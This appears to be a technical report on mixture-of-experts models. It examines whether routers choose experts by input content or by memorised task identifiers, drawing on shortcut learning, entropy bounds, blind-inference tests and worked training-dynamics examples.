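# Testing whether a router uses content or task identity by removing the identity signal

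## Routers, task identifiers and shortcuts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network made of several sub-networks, called experts, and a router (or gate) that assigns each input to one or more of them. The idea dates from the early 1990s. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern sparse form in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. In this form, only a few experts run for each input, so a model can hold far more parameters than it uses at a time. The design is now standard in large language models, as Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) note in *Slicing and Dicing*, and engineers also use it for vision and robotics.

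Many MoE models perform several tasks, and their designers often give the router a task identifier (task ID), which labels the task each input belongs to. The router can then choose experts based on relevant features of the input, which is content routing, or it can ignore the input and look up experts by label. We need to know which of these a trained router does because a router that uses only the label cannot reliably choose the right experts when that label is missing, wrong or new.

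### How an MoE layer works

Most current MoE models are transformers, which split text or an image into small pieces (tokens) and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. An MoE layer replaces that network with $N$ experts, $E_1$ to $E_N$, which are usually feed-forward networks themselves.

The layer receives a token's vector $x$. The router multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$, which has one row for each expert, and so obtains one score per expert, $h = Wx$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

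$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}$$

The layer then keeps the k experts with the largest weights (top-k selection), runs only those, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights. With $T$ for the set of selected experts, the output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

These are the formulas as Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) give them in *Switch Transformers*.

Suppose there are three experts, the input is $x = (2, 1)$, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and −1, and the softmax gives weights of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. With k = 2, only the first two experts run. If, for simplicity, expert 1 returns the number 10 and expert 2 returns 4, the layer's output is 0.705 × 10 + 0.259 × 4, or about 8.09. Shazeer and colleagues instead keep only the top k scores before applying the softmax, so the weights of the selected experts add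 up to one. In this example, those weights would be 0.731 and 0.269, and the output would be about 8.39. Fedus and colleagues set k to 1.

Real layers are larger. OLMoE, an open language model that Avinash (2026) examined in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, has 16 MoE layers with 64 experts each, and each layer runs 8 of its experts for every token. Other models choose experts once for a whole sequence or document.

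The router is trained together with the rest of the network. Because $p_i(x)$ multiplies the expert's output, an error in $y$ leads to corrections in both $W$ and the expert. The correction to $W$ changes the scores to reduce the error, regardless of which parts of the router's input they depend on.

A router can depend heavily on content even if its experts don't specialize in recognizable subjects such as medicine or algebra, so looking for such specialists would often fail to detect content routing. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) examined the experts in one layer of the language model gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, it found the 20 internal features that best predicted the expert's selection and grouped them by meaning. A single-subject expert would have had all 20 features in one group, but the average was 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. Experts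 in that layer therefore had some thematic coherence, but most handled a scattered collection of fine-grained patterns.

### Load balancing

A router trained without load balancing tends to send most of its inputs to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues described how this imbalance reinforces itself. The favoured experts get more training, so they improve faster, and the router then selects them more. The result is routing collapse, in which most inputs go to the same few experts whatever their task, and the other experts learn little. The imbalance also slows computation, because the experts often sit on different chips and the others must wait for the busiest one. In Fedus and colleagues' design, each expert has a fixed capacity per batch, and tokens sent to a full expert skip the layer.

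The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty that training minimises along with the error on the main task. Fedus and colleagues use

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, $P_i$ is the average weight that the router gives expert i over the batch, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With perfectly even routing the sum times N equals 1. If every token in a batch resembled the one in the example above and k were 1, expert 1 would receive everything and the figure would be 3 × 0.705, or about 2.1. The fractions $f_i$ are counts, through which no gradient can pass, but the averages $P_i$ respond smoothly to changes in $W$. Training therefore pushes down the weight of each expert in proportion to how busy it is. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled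 on 0.01, which balanced the load without disturbing the main task.

Too strong a penalty can do harm. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) points out that the pressure towards evenness may conflict with specialisation. A newer method adds a bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is idle. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) uses a variant, following the language model DeepSeek-V3, in which the bias affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get. In a study of more than 2,000 training runs, Li and colleagues found that most balancing settings they tried gave similar quality, though a badly tuned combination hurt models with very many experts.

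All of these methods control each expert's total load but don't constrain which inputs make it up. With three equally common tasks and three experts, a table that assigns each task its own expert balances the load perfectly, so an even load is not evidence that the router uses content.

### How a model receives its task

The most direct way to give a router the task's identity is to append a task vector to its input. Liang, Fan and colleagues (2022) did this in *M³ViT*, a vision model that performs several image-analysis tasks. Each task has a one-hot vector, a list with a one in that task's position and zeros in the positions of the other tasks. A small network turns this list into 64 numbers, and the model appends them to the token's vector before a single shared router scores the experts. In *MoE-ACT* (2026), the router of a two-armed robot model similarly receives a single list containing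 the robot's joint positions, a task vector and an average of the image tokens.

When the router is a single matrix, as in the formulas above, joining the vectors has a simple consequence. Write $t$ for the task vector. The matrix splits into a block that multiplies the content and a block that multiplies the label:

$$h = W_x x + W_t t$$

Each expert's score is a sum of a content part and a label part, and training is free to put the weight on either.

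Another method is to build a separate gate for each task and use the task label to select which gate runs. Liang and colleagues also tested this form, and *Sparsely Activated Mixture-of-Experts are Robust Multi-Task Learners* (2022) uses it for language tasks. Each gate still takes the token as input, so content can affect the choice of expert within a task. But an experimenter can no longer set the label to zero, because the model needs it to select a gate. *Mod-Squad* (2022) also gives every task its own gates, and it adds a task vector to the experts' input, so the label can influence the answer without passing through the router.

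Some routers use task identity by design. In *Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts* (2022), the router's only input is a task vector from a look-up table, so there is no need to test whether it uses content.

The task label can also be given in words. A designer may put a prefix such as "summarise:" before the text, or supply an instruction, as in the robot model of *Learning to See and Act* (2025), whose gating combines an encoded instruction with a learned task vector. Less obviously, all the examples of a task may share a template, a fixed wording around the part that varies, which can also reveal the task. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* that a one-layer transformer can route every sentence of a simplified language to the right expert by template alone.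 In their construction, the attention step separates the template, such as "… is spoken widely in …", from the sentence's subject, and the router's scores depend only on the template.

The template in that example identifies the task, but it also states the relation that the model has to complete, so it is relevant to the answer. And the router in a typical language model receives only the token's current vector, in which earlier layers have already mixed the template's wording with other information, so there is no separate task label to delete.

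An identity signal is anything that reveals the task or the source of the data without relying on the input's relevant content. Task IDs and templates can be identity signals, and so can unintended cues such as a dataset's typical brightness.

### Shortcut learning

A router that relies on an identity signal when its designers wanted it to route by content is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those in the real world. In this report, "shortcut" also means the cue that such a rule uses.

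*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed that image-recognition systems handled cows correctly in Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches. Most cows in training photographs stand on grass, so grass is a good predictor of the label "cow" until cows appear in other settings.

A medical case from the same year is closer to the problem of task labels, because the shortcut was the source of the data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients only by hospital scored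 0.861. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 at a third. Within each of the two original systems, where knowing the hospital is no help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733. The network was given no hospital label, but it could identify the hospital from the image, since another network trained to do so was right more than 99.9% of the time for both systems. The researchers could not rule out that other differences between the hospitals contributed to the drop at the third.

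Newer and larger models still have this problem. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, assigned each class in a standard image collection its own JPEG compression setting and varied how often the training images followed that assignment. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed by the same scheme as the training set, because a shortcut improves accuracy when the test set shares the training data's regularities.

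### Two routers that ordinary tests cannot tell apart

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general point with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons, which are smaller, appear in the other two corners. A classifier can sort the pictures by shape, position or number of white pixels. All three rules succeed on test pictures drawn the same way as the training pictures, so such a test cannot distinguish them.

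The same thing happens with routers. Suppose a model has two tasks, A and B, and two experts. The first number in each input, $x_1$, is always positive for task A and always negative for task B. The task vector is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. One router has learned to use only the content and gives the two experts the scores $x_1$ and $−x_1$. Another has learned to use only the task vector, which it takes as its scores. For an input from task A with $x_1 = 2$, the content router's scores are (2, −2) and the task-vector router's are (1, 0), so both send the input to expert 1. Both send every input from task B to expert 2.

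As long as each input carries its correct label, the two routers always choose the same expert. If the model passes on that expert's output unweighted, as in Nandakumar and colleagues' simplified layer, and the experts are the same, then the outputs and accuracy are identical too. A larger test set of the same kind would not distinguish the routers, nor would a chart of which expert handles which task, since both produce the same chart. Trained routers will often fall between these extremes, with some weight on $W_x$ and some on $W_t$, and ordinary accuracy does not reveal the proportion.

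Separating the two rules requires breaking the link between the cues. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, instruction A always comes with visual cue A and instruction B with visual cue B. The test swaps the pairs and records whether the robot follows the instruction or the visual cue. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what the model is for. This robot should follow the instruction, so the visual cue is the shortcut, whereas for a router that relies on a label and ignores the image, the label is the shortcut.

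Removing the task ID is also a way to test whether a router depends on it. *Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity* (Gan and Lei, 2025) calls this blind inference, which means running the trained model without the label and checking whether it keeps its routing and accuracy. In the example, replacing the task vector with zeros leaves the content router's scores unchanged, while the label router gives both experts a score of zero for every input.

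## Deciding whether the router should use the task identifier

Blind inference can show that a router depends on the task label, but that dependence is not always a fault. If a translation model has separate experts for French and German, its router cannot determine the target language from an English sentence alone, so it should use the label. Before running the test, the experimenter therefore has to decide what routing should depend on.

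Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers make such decisions, starting from a sample of 65 papers. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, but very few of the papers used a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a cue was relevant to the task, whether it would still work on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it would be harmful. These criteria can lead to a different conclusion than the statistical definition. For example, bright nights don't cause high tides, but the moon affects both, so a model could predict tides fairly well from how bright the night is. For a router, the most useful criterion is usually whether the task label will still point to the right expert wherever the model runs.

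### How much the input reveals about the task

What blind inference can fairly demand depends on how well the input alone identifies the task. Write $T$ for the task and $X$ for the input without its label. The conditional entropy

$$H(T \mid X) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,\log_2 p(t \mid x)$$

measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about the task remains once we know the input. It is zero if every input belongs to only one task. Its largest possible value is $H(T)$, the uncertainty before seeing the input, which it reaches when the input carries no information about the task. For two equally common tasks, $H(T)$ is 1 bit.

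Gan and Lei used three collections of small greyscale images: handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and items of clothing. A shoe looks nothing like a digit, so $H(T \mid X)$ is close to zero, and they treated the task ID as a weak hint to withdraw gradually during training. A blind inference test can require both routing and accuracy to stay good without the ID here. It should not require a separate expert for each task, because Gan and Lei expected a good router to group the digits with the characters, since both are written symbols, and to keep the clothing apart.

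*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) gives an example at the other extreme. The input is the pair (1, 2) and the label tells the model whether to add or multiply, so the right answer is either 3 or 2. If the two operations are equally common and apply to the same pairs of numbers, $H(T \mid X)$ is the full 1 bit. Without the label, no router can choose the operation better than chance, and the answer that minimises the expected squared error is 2.5, which is wrong for both operations. The experimenter therefore can't expect correct routing under blind inference, and even a good router should lose accuracy. If accuracy doesn't fall, the experimenter should suspect that something else in the data reveals the task.

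Many tasks fall in between. Suppose that addition problems always start with a 1 or a 2, and multiplication problems with a 2 or a 3, all equally often. An initial 1 or 3 identifies the operation, but half of all problems start with a 2, which leaves both operations equally likely. $H(T \mid X)$ is then 0.5 bits, and the best possible router picks the right operation 75% of the time. In blind inference, the experimenter can require near-perfect routing for problems that start with a 1 or a 3 but only chance performance for those that start with a 2, and should therefore report the two groups separately.

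*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes this kind of overlap as a common problem in multi-task learning, where a router may send one task's data to experts that specialise in another. It proposes giving the router a learned vector for each task in addition to the input. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) also gives the router a task ID alongside a compressed version of the data, and compares this design with versions that lack the ID. In such designs the router is meant to rely partly on the label, so the question for a removal test is whether it also uses the content where the content is informative.

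### Complications in applying the measure

The entropy $H(T \mid X)$ depends on what counts as the input $X$. *MoTE* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on five tasks that use the same instructional videos. For a clip of someone making french fries, the right answer may be the current action (cutting the potato into strips), the next one (soaking them in water) or the whole activity. The user's written question shows which of these they want, but the video doesn't. $H(T \mid X)$ is therefore high if $X$ is the video alone and close to zero if it includes the question. An experimenter has to decide whether the question is part of the input before removing any signal.

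A practical way to estimate the entropy is to train a separate classifier to predict the task from the input. Apart from sampling error, its average log loss on new data is at least $H(T \mid X)$, so the loss gives an upper estimate. A low loss shows that the input identifies the task, but the features that identify it may be irrelevant, as with the chest X-rays that revealed which hospital they came from.

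Uncertainty about the task doesn't always matter. For example, the pair (2, 2) gives 4 under both addition and multiplication. More generally, if the task and the input together determine the right expert, the uncertainty about the expert given the input is at most the uncertainty about the task given the input, $H(T \mid X)$, and it can be much smaller when tasks share experts.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, analysed how a missing task label affects performance when $H(T \mid X)$ is zero. In their setting, a model learns tasks one after another, each task has its own classes, the tasks' inputs never overlap, and the model must name the class without being told the task. The probability that it names the right class is the probability that it identifies the right task times the probability that it picks the right class within that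 task. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.72. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the two losses add up, in this case 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. This gives their first theorem, that if the loss from inferring the task is at most δ and the loss within the task is at most ε, the total is at most ε + δ. They also proved a converse, that a low total loss requires the model to do both well.

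So if removing the label leaves a model's performance within each task unchanged, any added loss comes from failing to infer the task. Where inputs overlap, this added loss is on average at least $H(T \mid X)$. For adding or multiplying the same pairs, the minimum is 1 bit, or 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units of the example above. Splitting the loss this way isn't exact for models whose tasks share answers or experts, because a wrong guess about the task may do no harm in those models.

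### When the label is the right cue and the input is the distraction

Mittal and colleagues tested whether routers learn to rely on a label when they should. They generated data in which every example has an input $x$ and a rule label $c$, drawn independently of each other, so the input carries no information about the rule. In the simplest version, $x$ consists of two random numbers and each rule has its own pair of coefficients:

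$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

With coefficients 1 and 1, the input (1, 2) gives 3, and with coefficients 2 and −1 it gives 0. Two other versions use sequences in which every element has its own rule. In one, designed for attention layers, the rule determines which other elements to look up and how to combine their contents. The other suits recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and its rule determines how the network's running state changes at each step. The models had to predict either $y$ or only its sign.

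The researchers compared four types of model. Three of them have as many experts as rules and take a weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

| Model | What determines the experts' weights |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing: one network receives $x$ and $c$, with no separate experts |
| Modular | $x$ and $c$, through training |
| Modular-op | $c$ only, through training |
| GT-Modular | $c$ only, fixed in advance with one expert for each rule |

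The experts receive both $x$ and $c$ in every version, so the three modular designs differ only in their routing. With enough capacity, a Modular system can compute anything that a Modular-op system can, since it could learn to ignore $x$ when it sets the weights. If it does worse, training has probably failed to find this solution.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, varying the number of rules from 2 to 32, the size of the model, the coefficients and the random starting point. GT-Modular performed best in most comparisons. Modular-op, whose router received only the label, generally did better than Modular, whose router received both the label and the input. This was also true on inputs more widely spread than those in training, and the advantage was clearest with many rules. Modular systems beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic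 systems sometimes did as well or better.

Even the label-only routers fell well short of GT-Modular. They left some experts underused and assigned several rules to others, according to the study's measures of collapse and specialisation. Removing the distracting input helped, but training still did not find the simple table that would have solved the problem. The study used generic training settings. Every expert also contributed to every answer, so a top-k router might behave differently.

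The appropriate test for these models is to hold the task label $c$ fixed, change the input $x$ and see whether the routing stays the same. Blind inference would be the wrong test, because a router that kept its choices after losing $c$ would be relying on $x$, which is irrelevant to the choice of expert.

### Routing by task on purpose

Some designers choose the expert by task, which leaves the router nothing to learn. Romero, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE*, built a Mixture of Task Experts for text embedding, which turns texts into vectors so that they can be compared. What counts as similar depends on the task. "Who was Isaac Newton?" and "Who was the father of Calculus?" refer to the same person, so their vectors should be close if the task is to measure similarity of meaning. For a search engine they should be far apart, since neither question answers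 the other. The text alone therefore isn't enough to determine the right vector. The model has four experts in each layer, for classification, clustering, search queries and search documents, and a short instruction before the text selects one of them for the whole text.

Romero and colleagues compared routing by task with a learned router that chooses experts token by token. Both versions had the same number of experts and received the same instructions, so the learned router could also use the task. Routing by task averaged 59.19 over 56 datasets, against 57.86 for the learned router, with the largest gain in retrieval (47.52 against 45.17).

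That comparison changes two things, because the task-based router also makes one choice for a whole text instead of one for each token. Ali and colleagues separated these changes in a video model of the same name. With five experts, average accuracy was 61.4% for a learned router choosing for each token, 62.1% for a learned router choosing once per example, and 62.9% for routing by the task label. About half of the gain came from making a single choice, and the rest from using the label. Running all five experts on every example gave 61.5%.

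A single choice may improve both learning and efficiency. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), which studies models that learn to predict how several environments behave, argues that token-level routing would show each expert only fragments of a sequence, making it hard to learn how events unfold over time. In machine translation, *Beyond Distillation* (2021) found that routing by task matched or exceeded the quality of token-level routing on datasets of 30 and 200 language pairs, and that the resulting models could process more text in a given time.

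Assigning experts by task is not always better than learning the routing. In *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM* (2025), a learned router did better than assigning experts explicitly. It used similar experts for related speaking tasks, such as describing different images, which a strict one-expert-per-task rule would have kept apart. Romero and colleagues' results for clustering fit the explanation that related tasks benefit from sharing experts. Clustering gained nothing from having its own expert, and they suggest it could share one with search documents.

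### Will the label be available in use?

A lookup table from task labels to experts is a reasonable design if every input will arrive with a correct label that contains everything the router needs. Designers should check whether these conditions will hold in deployment, since training data usually meets them by construction.

*Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) classifies continual-learning problems by whether the model receives the task identifier in training and whether it receives it in use. Inference without the identifier matters most for models that have it in training but not afterwards. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also considers whether a model without the identifier has to infer the task. For example, a model that learns the digits in pairs and has to name the digit must infer the task, because with the identifier it chooses between two digits, such as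 zero and one, but without it, it chooses among all ten.

Labels can help in training even if they will be missing later. Nandakumar and colleagues used them as training targets by penalising the router when it sent a token to any expert other than the one assigned to its task. In small models trained on synthetic sentences, this produced a much clearer match between tasks and experts at comparable accuracy, and the router needed no label as input. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) shows formally that without any labels, a model may separate the tasks correctly but cannot determine which expert should be matched to which task name.

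The task label may also be wrong, for instance when another program supplies it. Ali and colleagues built a selector that matches the user's question to a written description of each expert. It made no errors in their test, but the test had only ten questions per task, all generated by a language model, and excluded questions that were ambiguous or combined tasks.

A correct task label can still be too coarse, and a fixed set of labels has none for a task added later. Romero and colleagues met both problems when they tested their model on four kinds of task absent from training. They assigned each kind to an existing expert by hand. For example, they sent re-ranking (putting search results in a better order) to the retrieval experts. On average the model still beat a version without specialisation, but it did slightly worse on re-ranking, probably because some of those datasets contained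 unusually long queries and other material unlike the retrieval training data.

Ali and colleagues instead add a new expert for each new task and freeze the rest of the model. Accuracy on earlier tasks then doesn't change, but the resulting model averaged 61.0%, against 62.9% for one trained on all five tasks together. Someone must still recognise that a task is new. *iGSP* (2026), a method for models that combine images and text, automates that step. It compares each unlabelled query with stored averages for the known tasks and uses the router of the nearest one. If none is close enough, it bypasses the task-specific routers and uses the original pretrained model.

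## How a router comes to memorise task labels

The size of a router's first few updates shows when training will favour memorising which expert goes with each task label over using the content. The formula for the router's scores predicts what happens to the routing once the label is removed.

### The lookup table inside the router

Gan and Lei append a task vector $e(t)$ to the content after rescaling the content's entries to have mean 0 and variance 1, a step called LayerNorm. With the router's matrix split into two blocks as before, and a bias $b$ added, the scores are

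$$h = W_x\,\text{LayerNorm}(x) + W_t\,e(t) + b$$

The middle term takes only one value per task, so with N experts and K tasks it amounts to a table of N rows and K columns. Each entry is the amount a task adds to an expert's score. Gan and Lei use eight experts and three tasks, which gives 24 entries, none of which depends on $x$. They describe what their baseline router learned as a "linear mapping from ID → Expert".

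The softmax exponentiates the scores, so each term added in $h$ becomes a factor in the odds between two experts. A gap of 5 in the table multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148, and only an opposing gap of 5 from the content can cancel it. Because the terms are added, a given content vector also shifts the scores by the same amount whatever the label, so this router can't learn to use one feature for task A and a different one for task B.

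### The first training step

Take two equally common tasks and two experts, and suppose that expert 1 is right for task A and expert 2 for task B. The label $u$ is +1 for A and −1 for B. A single content feature $x$ has mean $0.3u$, plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters:

$$z = w_x x + w_t u$$

(The bias drops out because its gradient is zero when the tasks are equally common.) The router picks the right expert with probability $\sigma(uz)$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The quantity $uz$ is the margin, the amount by which the right expert's score exceeds the other's. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to

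$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(-uz)\,u^2], \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_x} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(-uz)\,ux]$$

The factor $\sigma(-uz)$ is the probability the router assigns to the wrong expert. When the weights are zero, it is 0.5 for every example. Since $u^2$ is 1 and $ux$ averages 0.3, the initial gradients are 0.5 for the label and 0.15 for the content.

After a small step of size η, the label adds 0.5η to the margin. The content adds 0.15η × 0.3 = 0.045η on average, which is 0.09 times as much. This ratio is $0.3^2$ because the content feature's mean, 0.3, enters twice, once in the gradient and once when the new weight multiplies the feature.

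Longer training may not correct this. When some combination of cues separates the classes perfectly, logistic regression converges towards the solution that achieves a given margin with the smallest weights. For two noise-free cues of size 1 and 0.3, that solution gets 92% of the margin from the larger cue and 8% from the smaller, the same ratio of 0.09. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* how harmful this preference for larger cues can be. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a perfectly reliable feature of size 1 and a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the answer 90% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time.

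Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proved a more general result for linear networks in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. The network learns a direction in the input faster when the clusters of training data have larger squared means along it, weighted by cluster frequency. In their experiments with larger networks, the shortcuts were easier to learn than the intended features but predicted the answer less well.

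### When the content wins

The label's advantage in the example depends on its size and on how little the content features add to the margin. Twelve independent content features, each with mean $0.3u$, together add 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 times as much to the margin as the label does. Shrinking the label to ±0.1 has a larger effect, because its contribution falls to a hundredth of its original value and even one content feature then adds nine times as much as the label.

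More generally, the relative influence of content and label on the first step depends on the squared lengths of the mean content vector and the label vector. A label vector of 64 numbers, the length that Liang and colleagues used, would count as much as 64 single ±1 labels if each entry were ±1 and changed sign between the tasks. Matching it would take about 711 content features of strength 0.3. LayerNorm fixes the overall size of the content vector but not that of the label vector $e(t)$, which is usually trained and can grow.

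The training algorithm matters too. Most large models, and Gan and Lei's, are trained with a version of Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. As Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *The Rich and the Simple*, Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each gradient. In the example, both weights therefore move by η on the first step, and the content adds 0.3 times as much to the margin as the label.

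| Content features of strength 0.3 | Content's contribution relative to a label of ±1, gradient descent | Same, Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 3.6 |

Vasudeva and colleagues also found that networks trained with Adam performed better than those trained with ordinary gradient descent on six benchmarks with misleading cues. So whether a router memorises its labels depends on its design. Some robot policies have shown the opposite failure and never learned to use a task tag.

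The content that dominates the first step is not necessarily relevant. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that networks copy simple features many times in their internal vectors, which gives those features extra weight in the final layer. Twelve copies of one brightness cue would add the same 1.08 as twelve independent features. But the copies would all share the same noise, so a router without the label could pick the right expert only 62% of the time, compared with 85% for independent features.

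### How a fitted label starves the content

The factor $\sigma(-uz)$ appears in the update of every weight, so as one cue increases the margin, the updates for all the others shrink. When the label alone gives a margin of 3, the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.047. A content weight still at zero then gets a gradient of 0.014 instead of 0.15, and at a margin of 5 it gets 0.002.

In the example, the content feature is available from the start, so its weight grows for a while. It levels off near 0.3, half of the 0.6 it would reach without a label, while the label's weight keeps rising. Content is probably at a greater disadvantage in real networks, because earlier layers must first learn to compute the useful features. By then, the label may have removed most of the error.

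Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They described how frequent features prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. In their simplified model, the time needed to reach a given confidence is inversely proportional to the size of the input and to its frequency. A task label has an advantage because it accompanies every example, whereas a particular pen stroke appears only in some.

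*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave the idea a precise definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a linearised network trained with the usual classification loss when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. In an example with two curved classes of points, the classes were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them. A network with 500 hidden units then used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a switch to Adam did not change this, so Adam's advantage in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments is not universal.

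Related work calls this tendency simplicity bias. In the experiments of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), every feature predicted the answer perfectly, but the networks relied only on the simplest one. Scrambling that feature reduced performance to chance (an AUC of about 0.5), while scrambling all the complex features left performance perfect. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a model can extract it, and found that the bias towards easily extracted features was greater in nonlinear models and grew with depth. A task label is as easy to extract as a feature can be, and in training it also predicts the answer perfectly.

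More training data may not stop a router from relying on task labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) argues that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature when the improvement in its predictions outweighs the added complexity. More data can cause this move if the shortcut sometimes fails, because its errors add up. A task label that is always correct in training produces no errors, so by this argument the router would not switch however large the dataset.

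### When experts and router learn together

The derivation assumed that the right expert for each task was fixed in advance. In practice the experts start out nearly interchangeable, and which one is right for a task depends on what they learn. Suppose two experts return the numbers $E_1$ and $E_2$, the model outputs their weighted average $\hat{y}$, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for the score difference is then

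$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p_1 p_2\,(E_1 - E_2)(\hat{y} - y)$$

This is zero when the experts agree, so neither the label nor the content can affect the routing until the experts begin to differ.

Once the experts differ, the label regains its advantage. In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) analysed a router that initially treats several groups of inputs alike. They showed that how fast the groups' routes separate at first depends on the groups' feature vectors, while updates to the shared bias cancel out. In the two-task example, the average feature vectors are (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, −1), with the content first and the label second. Under the paper's formula, the content again contributes 0.09 times as much as the label, whether or not the experts are training at the same time. The experts' current outputs determine which expert gets which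 task, so a small accidental difference can decide the assignment.

Training then reinforces that assignment. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) showed in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that each token adds a multiple of the router's input to the selected expert's row of the router. Over training, the row becomes a weighted sum of the inputs sent to that expert. If the expert receives only task A, all of those inputs contain the same $e(A)$, while the content vectors vary and partly cancel. In their formulation, experts that the router doesn't select get no gradient from the main task, so they don't learn to handle task A.

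Load balancing can weaken the content signal further. The usual balancing penalty sends every token's gradient to every row of the router, which pulls the rows towards one another. Ahrac and colleagues trained two language models of a billion parameters that differed only in the balancing method. With the penalty, the average cosine similarity between rows (1 means the same direction) was 0.57 to 0.63 in the three layers they examined. With adjustable biases, it was 0.13 to 0.32. Similar rows give an input similar scores for different experts. These models had no task labels, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would affect the router weights that act on the label.

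An established assignment is also slow to change. In Xu and colleagues' two-expert model, an expert with a constant advantage takes about 54 units of time to rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5, but about 506 units if it starts from 0.001. Meanwhile, the experts adapt to the inputs they receive, which removes some of the error that could have changed the routes. Theory covers only simplified cases of this interaction, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) leaves joint training of experts and routers as an open question.

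### Routers that find clusters from content alone

Routers don't need labels to find structure in their inputs. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* for a family of regression problems. The inputs come from several clusters with different means. Each cluster has its own function to learn, plus a shared function whose sign and strength vary between clusters so that its contributions sum to zero. Kawata and colleagues also proved that in one such problem a single network never finds the shared function, because the gradients from different clusters cancel.

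The mixture succeeds when trained in four stages. First, the experts train while the router's weights stay at zero, and small random differences lead the experts to start learning different clusters' functions. Second, the router takes one large-batch step, which aligns each expert's row of router weights with the mean of the cluster that expert has begun to learn. Third, the experts restart from random weights and learn from the inputs they now receive. The fourth stage fits their output layers. The first stage must be long because the router's gradient carries little information about the clusters until the experts have partly specialised.

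Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, proved that a router and experts trained together to reproduce a reference mixture of experts recover its pairs of experts and router rows one after another, with the experts guiding the router. In their setting, the inputs form no separate clusters, and every expert contributes to each answer.

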